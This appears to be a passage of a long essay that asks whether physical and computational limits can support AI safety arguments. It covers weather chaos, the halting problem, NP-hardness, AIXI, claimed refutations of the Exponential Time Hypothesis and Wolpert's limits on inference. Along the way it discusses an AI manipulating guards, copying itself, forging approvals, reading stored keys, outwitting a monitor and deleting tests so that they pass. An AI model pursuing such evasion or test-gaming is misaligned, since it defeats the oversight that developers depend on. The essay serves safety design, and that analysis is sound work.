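Turbulent air may be even harder to predict. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that in some fluids, better measurements cannot extend a forecast beyond a fixed time. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* with swirls of different sizes. In idealised turbulence, a swirl half as wide as another takes about 63% as long to turn over, and errors spread from small swirls to large ones at roughly that pace. If an error takes four days to spread through the last doubling in swirl size, spreading through the previous doubling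 takes 2.5 days, the one before that 1.6 days, and so on. The total never exceeds about 11 days, however small the swirl in which the error begins.

Real air has no swirls below a certain size, and at those smaller scales the logarithmic rule applies again. For a wind of ten metres a second and swirls a kilometre wide, the formulas that Valadão and colleagues use imply that measuring ten times more precisely at these scales would extend the forecast by less than a hundredth of a second. The random motion of molecules also matters at these scales.

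### Is ten days the limit for weather?

According to *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place. Newer work suggests this limit depends on what counts as useful.

Forecasters often score a forecast by how well its predicted departures from the average for the time of year correlate with the actual departures. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and they usually treat 0.6 as the lowest useful score. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this standard to AI models that learn from about 40 years of weather records. Forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed above 0.6 for 9.1 days with their own model and 9.3 days with Pangu-Weather, a well-known AI model.

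Beating the historical average is an easier standard. *ChaosBench* (2024) found that the European weather centre's ensemble, which combines many forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, beat that average for about 15 to 20 days. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024) gives two weeks as the conventional limit. So by the standard Heninger and Johnson chose, ten days was too short.

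In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge the two-week limit. They ran GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, from 732 starting times in 2020. After each run, they compared the forecast with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, and ran the model again. The adjustments cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In 61 cases that they calculated more precisely, the correlation between forecast and actual weather stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days.

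But Vonich and Hakim could find these starting conditions only because they already knew the weather that followed. They present the result as proof that such conditions exist, and leave open whether anyone could find them in time to make a real forecast. Some of the adjustments also seem to have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When they ran Pangu-Weather from the same starting conditions, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

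AI weather models generally lack the butterfly effect, the very rapid growth of tiny errors that physics-based simulations show. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) describes earlier studies that found this absence in Pangu-Weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute it to training data that leave out small, fast motions. When they ran the version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward an hour at a time instead of a day, tiny errors grew much faster and forecasts stayed useful for 2.0 days instead of 9.3.

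This could mean that GraphCast is easy to steer towards the right answer because it leaves out the processes that make real weather unpredictable. Vonich and Hakim instead conclude that, because their forecasts matched real weather, small errors may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz thought. The evidence doesn't yet settle which explanation is right. Either way, the version of GraphCast they used works on a grid with cells about 110 kilometres wide, so the result doesn't show whether anyone could predict a particular thunderstorm a month ahead.

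Chaos probably limits how far ahead weather can be forecast, but nobody knows exactly how far. A designer who needed the limit to be ten days would be relying on a number that researchers still dispute.

### Steering without predicting

Even a firm limit on prediction may not limit what an AI can achieve. Good pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. This keeps the ball away from the chaotic part of the table, so they don't have to forecast 12 bounces. Heninger acknowledges this in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, but thinks that chaos still limits skill. One reader replied that control usually means avoiding chaotic situations.

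Readers of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* made the same point about weather. People cope with it mainly by preparing for whatever comes, and a sensible AI would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. One reader added that chaos can make a system easier to steer, because small pushes grow just as small errors do. NASA used this in the 1980s to send a spacecraft to a comet using little fuel, by making small corrections and swinging the spacecraft past the Moon several times.

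Others replied that this works only if the AI can keep intervening. If it loses contact, the system soon drifts off course. Someone else who is also watching and correcting the system can cancel the AI's small pushes, even if they are much less intelligent. This suggests that cutting an AI's access could end its influence over a chaotic system, even if the AI understands that system better than anyone.

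*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects to the argument that chaos would prevent a superintelligence from overpowering humanity. If planning required accurate predictions of chaotic systems, people couldn't plan either, yet they build cities and win wars. The objection works against that argument, but not against the narrower claim that certain forecasts are impossible.

Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) acknowledges that people can predict some human behaviour long in advance, and asks whether some aspects of it are chaotic. Even if they are, a manipulator can watch how someone reacts and adjust. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* mentions Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator who persuaded two armed bank robbers over the phone to surrender. A commenter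 doubted that this was so remarkable, because surrendering may have been in the robbers' interest. Still, Voss didn't have to predict the whole conversation, because he could respond to each thing they said.

### What DeepMind's list of limits leaves open

In *From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 report that has since been revised, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider what might follow human-level AI. By their standard, a superintelligence would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They write that even this system would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they list six kinds of limit.

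The first is fundamental physics, including the limits that Lloyd used. The second is real time, because an AI has to wait for the result of an experiment if nobody can simulate it accurately enough. The paper's examples are the weather, living organisms, economies and societies. The third is physical manipulation, since some arrangements of matter are impossible to make with finite space and energy, and making the others takes time and resources. The fourth is ignorance, because no measurement is perfectly precise. The last two are problems that are too hard to compute in practice and questions that no computer can answer.

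Genewein and colleagues then point out that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could do particular things, such as cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate.

Brain simulation shows why. If simulating neurons and their connections is enough, 10¹⁸ logic steps a second might do, and a one-gigawatt data centre could run a million such brains. If the simulation has to follow every atom, it needs to update about 10²⁶ atoms 10¹⁵ times a second. That is at least 10⁴¹ steps a second, more than Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter could perform. The physical limits are the same in both cases, so feasibility depends on how much detail the simulation needs, which is a question about biology. Heninger and Johnson think that chaos might force modellers to simulate proteins or even atoms, but nobody knows whether it does.

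The limits could also be wrong. One commenter on *Intelligence Is Not Magic* suspected that some supposedly fundamental laws are only features of people's models. Von Neumann's mistake about heat is a small example. Physicists have tested the light-speed limit and the uncertainty principle far more thoroughly than he could test his guess, so designers can rely on them with more confidence. Yudkowsky allows designers to use these limits when they build barriers.

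None of the three bounds that protected the payroll program (the agent's ignorance of the password, its limited speed and its inability to fool the reviewer) is a law of physics. An AI that could do anything physically possible might overcome all three, so we would find the same bugs by assuming such an AI as by assuming an omnipotent one. The table pairs each limit with a premise that someone might want to use in a safety argument.

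| Limit | Safety premise | Is the limit tight enough to help? |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's limit | The AI cannot try every 256-bit key on a gigawatt of power | Yes, if its computer erases at least one bit per key. The search would take about 10⁴⁰ years. A computer that erased almost nothing could avoid this limit |
| Margolus–Levitin limit | The AI cannot act before an engineer responds | No. One kilogram could take up to 5 × 10⁵⁰ steps a second |
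| Bekenstein bound | The AI cannot copy itself onto a memory stick | No. The bound for a ten-gram stick is about 10³⁹ bits, and a model made of a trillion 16-bit numbers needs only 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| Speed of light | An AI on Earth cannot react to an event on Mars within three minutes | Yes. On Earth the limit rarely helps, because a signal could reach the other side of the planet in 0.07 seconds |
| Chaos in the weather | The AI cannot know whether it will rain in a particular town a year from today | Probably. But an AI that needs rain can wait for it |
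| Chaos in human behaviour | The AI cannot manipulate a guard, because it cannot predict what he will do | No. It can watch how he reacts and adjust |
| Real time | The AI cannot learn the result of a five-year drug trial in less than five years | Only if no simulation or shorter experiment would give the answer |
| Physical manipulation | The AI cannot build a factory overnight | Unknown. Building takes time, but nobody has worked out a useful minimum from physics |

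## What the theory of computation allows

The last two limits that Genewein and colleagues list come from mathematics: some problems are too hard to compute in practice, and some questions cannot be answered by any computer. The theorems behind these limits are narrower than they sound, though people are tempted to use both limits in safety arguments.

### The halting problem

Every program either stops eventually or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936, in slightly different terms, that no program can determine which will happen for every program and every input.

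To see why, suppose such a program exists and call it H. Given any program's code and an input, H always correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever". We can then write a program D that reads a program's code, uses H to predict what that program would do with its own code as input, and does the opposite. If H outputs "halts", D enters an endless loop, and if H outputs "runs forever", D halts. When D is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts for it. H is wrong in either case, so it cannot exist.

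The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it can still be possible to work out what a particular program will do. In 2024 an online group called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished working out which Turing machines (simple abstract computers) with five states and two symbols halt when started on a blank tape. There are nearly 17 trillion of these machines, and any that halts does so within 47,176,870 steps.

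It can still be very hard to tell whether a single program will stop. For example, a few lines of code can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have been unable to determine whether that search ever stops since the question was raised in 1742.

The theorem restricts designers as well as AI systems. Suppose the company with the payroll program wants a checker that determines whether any given piece of code would ever delete a test. For any program P, we can write code that runs P where it can't touch the tests and then deletes one. This code deletes a test exactly when P halts, so a perfect checker would solve the halting problem. By the same reasoning, no mechanical procedure could give the right verdict on every design in the omnipotence test.

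Instead of a perfect checker, the company can use one that sometimes returns "not proven" and reject any code that gets that result, though this will also block some harmless changes. It can also make the agent write in a restricted language where every loop has a fixed limit, so that every program halts.

An AI can avoid the hard cases too. To break into a server, it only has to understand the software on that server. So although no AI that runs on a computer can solve the halting problem, this limit offers almost no protection.

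### Hard problems with easy cases

A salesman wants to visit a list of cities and return home without exceeding a certain distance. He can quickly check a given route by adding up the distances, but finding one that is short enough may be much harder.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for all its cases would yield a quick method for every problem in NP.

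The traveling salesman problem and 3-SAT are both NP-hard. In 3-SAT, a computer receives a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false" and must determine whether some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies them all. With 100 variables, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, or about 10³⁰.

NP-hardness is a claim about a problem's hardest cases, and typical cases may be easy. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve versions of this problem with huge numbers of variables. Their formulas have a lot of structure, so setting one variable often determines many others. Even random 3-SAT formulas are mostly easy when they have few clauses per variable. The hardest ones tend to have a little over four clauses per variable, where it is least clear whether a solution exists.

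Finding a good answer can also take much less computation than finding a perfect one. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. The number of possible tours has about 99,000 digits. By June, researchers had proved that no tour could be more than 69 units shorter than his, which was 855,597 units long. That would have been good enough for a delivery company. They didn't prove that his tour was the shortest until May 2004, and the whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer.

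An AI might still be able to plan a takeover of a computer network even though optimal planning is NP-hard. People already break into networks without finding the best possible plan. An attacker can settle for a slow or clumsy plan, and can choose a network where the problem is easy.

### How programs win at Go

A Go board has 361 points, each of which can be empty, black or white, so there are 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷². Only about 1.2% of them are legal. In 2016 the computer scientist John Tromp calculated the exact number of legal positions, which is about 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰.

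Lloyd, who calculated the limits of the ultimate laptop, later estimated that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. Even if each operation had examined a different Go position, only one position in 2 × 10⁵⁰ would have been covered, so no computer will ever win at Go by examining every position.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. It used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, so it could ignore most moves and stop searching long before the end of the game. Its successor AlphaZero examined about 16,000 positions a second. In two hours, it could examine about 10⁸ positions, or one in every 10¹⁶² legal positions.

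AlphaGo only had to play better than Lee to win, not perfectly. Nobody knows what perfect play looks like on a full board, and the calculation with Lloyd's figure gives no reason to think that people are close to it.

Programs that search so little have weak spots. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a program that could normally beat any professional. He used a strategy that researchers had found by training another AI to exploit the program. An engineer who needs an AI to be right every time should worry about such weak spots, but nobody should rely on an attacker running into one.

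### AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run

In 2000 Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote DeepMind's report, proposed AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It is designed to collect as much reward as possible by some final step, without being told what kind of world it is in.

AIXI therefore considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards. It discards those that disagree with what it has seen so far and gives each of the others a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. Shorter programs, which are simpler explanations, count for more. AIXI then chooses the plan π with the highest score,

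score(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, π),

and takes the first action in it. The sum covers every program q that fits the past, and R(q, π) is the total future reward if q really is the world and the agent follows π. A plan specifies what to do after each possible observation.

Suppose only two programs fit, one of 3 bits and one of 5 bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Plan A would earn 10 in the first world and nothing in the second, while plan B would earn 4 in the first and 30 in the second. Plan A scores 10/8 = 1.25, and plan B scores 4/8 + 30/32, or about 1.44. AIXI chooses plan B, although it considers the first world four times as likely.

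In the full model, infinitely many programs might fit the observations, and some of them run for a very long time without producing anything. Running AIXI requires determining whether such a program will eventually produce the right observations or run forever. No computer can run AIXI, because the halting problem rules out any method that determines this for every program.

A computer can approximate the weights from below. It runs more and more programs for longer and longer, and adds a program's weight to a running total once the program has reproduced the observations. The total never falls, and it gets as close as you like to the true value. But no general method can calculate how far it still has to rise, because a program that has run for a billion steps without reproducing the observations may do so on the next step.

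The agent's choices may not improve as steadily. In the example, if the 3-bit program finishes early and the 5-bit program takes a year, the approximation ranks plan A higher for a year and then switches to plan B.

Hutter also described a version that a computer could run in principle, which considers only programs up to a certain length and limits their running time. A maximum length of 1,000 bits would leave about 10³⁰¹ programs to consider, far more than Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations. Practical versions use a much narrower range of models. Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built one that learned to play noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man.

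AIXI has unlimited computing power, but it starts out knowing nothing about its world and has to learn from what it observes. A designer who imagines an AI with unlimited computing power therefore removes fewer limits on its capabilities than one who imagines an AI that knows every fact.

The proof that nobody can build AIXI doesn't put a useful limit on the agents people can build, just as the number of Go positions didn't put a useful limit on AlphaGo.

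### Encryption that rests on a guess

Unlike a one-time pad, a cipher with a short, reusable key is secure only if breaking it takes too long to be practical. Cryptographers call the claim that breaking it takes that long a hardness assumption.

NP-hardness wouldn't be enough to support such a claim. A cipher would be useless if only a few of its keys were hard to find, so almost every randomly chosen key must be hard to find. Nobody has proved this for any cipher of this kind, and a proof would also show that P and NP are different. But even if P and NP are different, every practical cipher could still be easy to break.

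Hardness assumptions sometimes fail suddenly. SIKE was a candidate in the US government's search for encryption that quantum computers could not break. Cryptographers had studied its underlying method for 11 years when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE's smallest version in 2022. Their attack used mathematics from a neighbouring field and took about an hour on an ordinary processor.

A hardness assumption can mean that no fast method exists, in which case no AI could find one. It can also mean that a fast method may exist but nobody will find it, which assumes a limit on the abilities of whoever is looking. The evidence for both is mostly the same, that clever people have tried to find a fast method and failed. This is good evidence about attackers who are roughly as clever as those people, but much weaker evidence about an AI that is far better at mathematics.

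### Is the Exponential Time Hypothesis false?

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic said that their AI systems had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), one of the best-known hardness assumptions in computer science. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables.

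Researchers already had methods that need only about 2^(0.39n) steps for a problem with n variables. For 100 variables, that is about 5.5 × 10¹¹ steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for trying every answer. Under ETH, researchers cannot keep lowering the 0.39 towards zero. *Shock, vindication, regret*, an AFP report in The Standard, overstates the hypothesis by describing it as the idea that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every answer.

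Each company has published a method that it says needs at most

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

steps, apart from minor factors, for some constant C. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the method would eventually beat 2^(cn) for every c. It shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when n is 2¹⁶, 0.75 when n is 2⁶⁴ and 0.5 when n is 2²⁵⁶.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the dates. OpenAI dated its preprint, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false*, 17 October, revised it on 25 October and announced it on 26 October. Anthropic's preprint, *A 2^(o(n)) time algorithm for 3-SAT*, is also dated 26 October.

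Both companies also released versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. This check catches errors in the reasoning, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, a prominent sceptic of ETH, are helping to organise an independent review. OpenAI also asked a group including the proposers of ETH to examine the result, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

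Researchers differ in how firmly they accept the refutations. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote on 28 October, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), that he had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that ETH was "toast". Brunner and colleagues treat ETH as false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), another November preprint, states only that the two companies "claim to refute" it, and DeepMind's report calls their results candidate refutations. In early December, Eurasia Review still described them as claims. None of these accounts reports the outcome of the review, so the refutations remain candidates.

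Even if they are correct, their practical effect would be small. Fortnow points out that the new method doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Brunner and colleagues instead use an older, weaker hypothesis from 1990, which the new methods don't contradict, and prove that many results based on ETH still hold in a slightly weaker form.

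In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimated how large a formula must be before Anthropic's method beats the best earlier ones. His preprint, written with Anthropic's Claude models, improves the method, but the formula must still have about 2^(8.6 billion) variables for 3-SAT in general. In a much easier version of the task, with as many clauses as variables, it must have about 2⁴²⁰ clauses. Just reading a formula that long would take more operations than Lloyd's estimate for the history of the universe.

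A designer who had relied on ETH to keep an AI from solving some 3-SAT problem would now have a premise that may well be false, but the AI would be no closer to solving the problem. ETH could also be true and an attacker could still take only a few seconds to solve the particular formula that mattered. A safety argument depends on how many steps an attacker would take to solve one particular problem, whereas ETH describes how the number of steps in the worst case grows as formulas get larger.

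The episode also weakens the argument from human failure. Specialists had studied ETH for 27 years, and if the proofs are correct, AI systems found what nearly all of them had missed. *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) reports two different disproofs of another hardness assumption, both found with AI. Neither result breaks a cipher in use. But a company that trusts a cipher because no mathematician has broken it should give that fact less weight when the attacker might be such an AI.

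### Limits that can stay in a safety argument

The omnipotence test removes every computational limit from a safety argument. Designers can reasonably restore a limit if somebody has proved that it holds for every computer and if it covers the exact task that safety depends on.

Such a proof also exists for preventing forgery. Suppose the self-pausing AI needs a programmer's approval before it uses a new ability, and the company wants to ensure that the AI can't forge that approval. The company numbers the possible requests and secretly picks two random numbers, a and b, from 0 to 100. The approval code for request m is the remainder when a × m + b is divided by 101. If a is 37 and b is 5, the code for request 20 is the remainder of 745, which is 38.

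The AI sees that request 20 has the code 38 and tries to forge an approval for request 21. The right code is 38 + a, minus 101 if the sum is over 100. For every possible a, exactly one b gives request 20 the code 38, so all 101 values of a are still equally likely. The AI has one chance in 101, however fast it computes. If the company uses a prime number near 10³⁰ instead of 101, the AI has one chance in about 10³⁰. The company must pick a new a and b after each approval.

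This limit can stay in the argument, but it covers only forgery. The machine that checks the codes has to store a and b, so the AI might read them there. It might also persuade the programmer to approve the request. The company needs separate reasons to believe that neither will happen.

A hardness assumption belongs in the barriers around an AI, where Yudkowsky already allows designers to estimate the AI's realistic powers. They should state the assumption as the number of steps needed to break the key they actually use, leave a wide margin, and have a backup in case someone finds a shortcut. Landauer's limit can rule out trying every key, but not a shortcut. If the AI's good behaviour depends on it never breaking the cipher, the design still has the bug that the omnipotence test is meant to find.

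An analysis of an AI design should leave out any argument that the AI cannot do something because the general problem is undecidable or NP-hard, or because there are too many possibilities to search. In 2015, the same reasoning would have implied that no program could beat Lee Sedol at Go.

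## Why no agent inside the world can know everything

In a universe with no chaos and no limit on how fast signals travel, an AI with unlimited computing power would escape nearly all the limits set by physics and the theory of computation. But if it were part of that universe, there would still be facts it could not know. This complicates the omnipotence test, in which Yudkowsky supposes that the AI "suddenly knew all facts".

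### Agents that are part of the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives in the world she wants to change. Her brain is made of the same matter as everything else, and she has to reason about her own decisions along with other events. Emmy and any AI that runs on a real computer are embedded agents, meaning they are part of the world they reason about and act on.

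The simplest obstacle for an embedded agent is size. A memory of n bits can be in 2ⁿ different states. If the world contains that memory and at least one other bit that varies independently, the world can be in at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ states, so the memory can't have a separate state for each. With three bits of memory and one bit elsewhere, 8 states would have to represent 16. Adding memory doesn't help, since the added memory is also part of the world. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that an agent inside a simulation, such as a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, has less capacity than the world that contains it, however large the agent grows.

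However, an agent can know a fact without storing it. A short program can work out the millionth digit of π when asked, and a program can even contain a full description of its own code. In an orderly enough world, a small agent might be able to work out any fact on request. To rule that out, we need a fact that the agent would get wrong no matter how it worked.

### A question that every device gets wrong

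The physicist David Wolpert showed in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) that for every agent inside the world, there is some fact it cannot know. He defined an inference device, a formal model of any physical system that answers questions about the universe containing it. The system could be an astronomer with a telescope, a weather computer together with the person who reads its output, or an AI. Wolpert argues that observing, predicting, remembering and controlling share one mathematical structure, so the same definition covers them all.

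Let U be the set of all possible complete histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions, X and Y, on U. For each history u, X(u) is the device's setup, including the question it receives, and Y(u) is its answer, either "yes" or "no". The device must be able to give both answers.

A fact such as the state of the sky at noon also depends on the history, so we can write it as Γ(u). The device infers Γ if, for each possible value γ, some set-up x guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to γ?" The guarantee means that in every history with X(u) = x, Y(u) is "yes" exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

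*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives an abstract example with only three histories. The version below adds weather to make it concrete.

| History | Question | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Will it be clear? | Yes | Clear |
| b | Will it be cloudy? | No | Clear |
| c | Will it be clear? | No | Cloudy |

The device infers the state of the sky, because it answers each question correctly in every history where it receives that question.

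Now ask a device about itself: "Is your answer to this question 'no'?" Suppose there are only two possible histories, one for each answer.

| History | Device's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No |
| b | No | Yes |

The device is wrong in both histories, and adding more histories would not change that. To answer this question correctly, the device would need a set-up in which Y(u) is "yes" exactly when Y(u) is "no", and no history can satisfy that. Every inference device therefore fails to infer at least one fact.

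The trick resembles Turing's program that does the opposite of what its predictor outputs. But Turing's theorem is about what programs can compute, while Wolpert's covers devices with powers no computer has. Wolpert points out that his theorem would hold in a finite universe with no chaos or quantum effects, and for agents that could solve the halting problem or send signals faster than light.

The question can also be about something outside the device. Suppose an engineer wires a lamp to come on at noon if an AI answers "no" at eleven, and to stay off if it answers "yes". At ten she asks the AI whether the lamp will be on at noon. The AI can't answer correctly, although nothing about the lamp is random. Wolpert shows that in a deterministic universe no special wiring is needed. Take every state the universe could be in at eleven with the AI answering "yes", and work out what each would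 become by noon. Then ask the AI whether the universe at noon will be in a state other than those noon states.

The theorem applies even in the omnipotence test, where the AI doesn't have to work anything out because the designer supposes that it knows. If the engineer somehow learned that the lamp would be on and told the AI, the AI could repeat this only by answering "yes", which would keep the lamp off.

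A second device might predict the lamp. But if the company joins the two devices, the combined system is also an inference device, and it also gets some question wrong. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future. Wolpert concludes that even a deterministic universe could not contain an intellect that reliably predicted everything.

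None of this gives designers much protection. The theorem shows that complete knowledge is impossible, but the missing fact may have no bearing on anyone's safety. An AI could know every password, every weak lock and every guard's habits, and still be unable to answer correctly about the lamp.

### Two devices that watch each other

A company might want its monitoring program to know as much as the AI it monitors. Wolpert's second theorem limits this, because it shows that two distinguishable devices can't both infer each other. Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if every set-up of one can occur together with every set-up of the other.

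Suppose that the AI and the monitor are distinguishable and that each can always infer the other's answer. Then there is a history in which somebody asks the monitor "Is the AI's answer 'yes'?" and asks the AI "Is the monitor's answer 'no'?" The monitor is right only if the two answers are the same, and the AI is right only if they are different, so at least one of them must be wrong.

One of the two devices may still be able to infer the other. In a group where every pair is distinguishable, at most one device can infer all the rest. The theorem doesn't specify which one, so a designer can't assume that it will be the monitor. Wolpert also considers devices that are right only with some probability, and finds that the error rates of two such devices are related in a way that resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

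Wolpert defines a more demanding ability called strong inference, which combines knowledge with control. One device strongly infers another if, for every set-up of the second device and every yes-or-no question about the second's answer, the first has a set-up that both forces the second into that set-up and answers the question correctly. He uses this to define a strong inference device, his counterpart of a universal computer (one that can imitate any other computer). He proves that no universe can contain more than one strong inference device. Anyone who applies the omnipotence test to several AIs therefore can't suppose that each has complete knowledge of the others and complete power over them.

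These results assume that knowing something means being able to answer questions about it. Game theorists and logicians often use a looser definition, on which an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every history the agent considers possible. We can then describe an omniscient agent by supposing that it considers only the actual history possible. But Wolpert objects that we could describe a rock on the Moon that knows whether it is in sunlight in the same way. The looser definition also implies that anybody who knows the product of two huge prime numbers knows the primes. Wolpert's own definition suits the omnipotence test better, because an AI's code can act only on knowledge it can use.

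Someone could still object that at eleven the AI knows it is answering "no" and knows the lamp will come on, but has no way to give a true answer. On this view, the theorem limits what the AI can report, not what it can know. However, an AI that knows its own choices faces a different problem.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. Demski and Garrabrant use this choice to show how self-knowledge can lead to a bad decision. Their agent knows its own code and the code of its world, in which it receives whatever it takes. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "If I take $5, I get x dollars, and if I take $10, I get y dollars." If it proves one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

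There should be no such proof, since $10 is more than $5. Yet if the agent has enough time to search, it finds one and takes the $5.

The trouble comes from the logician's use of "if". In standard logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. If the agent in fact takes the $5, then "If I take $10, I get nothing" is true simply because it doesn't take the $10. Let P be the statement "If I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get nothing." The argument then runs as follows:

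1. Suppose that P has a proof. With enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. The agent gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
3. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this itself, because it knows its own code.
4. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, states that a system that can prove "if P has a proof, P is true" can also prove P.
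5. P therefore has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The argument is valid, though it looks circular. Thinking for longer would not help the agent, because it hasn't made a logical mistake or believed anything false.

Switching from proofs to probabilities doesn't solve the problem. To calculate the expected value of taking the $10, an agent would normally divide by the probability that it takes the $10. If the agent is certain that it won't, it has to divide zero by zero.

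Leaving the agent slightly unsure of what it will do lets it do the calculation, but the result may still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that nearly always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it would be malfunctioning at the time. If it turns left for that reason, its reasoning is flawed.

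Designers could also make the agent occasionally try each option at random, so that it learns what happens. This often works, but only if the agent can't predict when it will experiment, and an AI that knew every fact could predict that. The results can mislead, too. Suppose an agent applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The agent might get away with a single random theft that the interviewer couldn't foresee, but it would never get the job if its policy were to steal.

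People take the $10 without any of this trouble. Someone who is sure he will take it might think that he would have to be blind to take the $5, which is absurd but harmless, because the thought still counts against the worse option. Demski and Garrabrant use the problem to show that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how an embedded agent should assess an option it isn't going to take. They are not worried that intelligent machines will be confused by knowing their own actions.

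The omnipotence test needs some such theory because it asks what a program would choose if it had every option. Suppose the payroll agent that will use any method to make the tests pass already knows that it is going to fix the bug properly. Then "If I delete the test, the company will go bankrupt" and "If I delete the test, everyone will be delighted" are both true in the logician's sense, because the agent won't delete the test. If the agent happens to rely on the first statement, it leaves the test alone and seems harmless. A reviewer could then approve the design for a reason unrelated to its safety.

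### Putting AIXI inside its world

AIXI, the ideal learning agent that considers every program that could be producing its observations, avoids this problem because it stands outside its world, as Alexei does. It considers only worlds that a computer could run, and no computer can run AIXI, so it never considers a world that contains itself. It therefore assumes that nothing in the world can change how it makes choices. That assumption is false for an AI on a real computer, since somebody could edit its code or unplug it.

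In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine what happens when AIXI treats its own actions as part of the world. This version, which they call joint AIXI, uses the same set of programs to predict its actions and its observations, whereas ordinary AIXI predicts only how the world will respond to its actions. A program gains weight if it predicted the agent's past actions well, so joint AIXI treats its own behaviour as evidence about what kind of world it is in.

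Wyeth and Hutter consider a simple world in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same number back as its reward. A person would spot the rule after a few turns. Ordinary AIXI also learns it, because "copy the action" is a short program. But on some endless sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match the action.

Because some programs stop producing output, joint AIXI reserves some probability for the history ending at the next step. When Wyeth and Hutter rescale its predictions to remove this possibility, it learns the copying rule, whatever actions it takes. It also learns any other deterministic world. The original version therefore falls short because it still assigns some probability to no number appearing, not because it predicts the wrong number.

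This failure is much narrower than the one people often attribute to AIXI. The proof relies on actions chosen specifically to cause trouble. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose those actions itself, or whether rescaling also works in worlds that involve chance.

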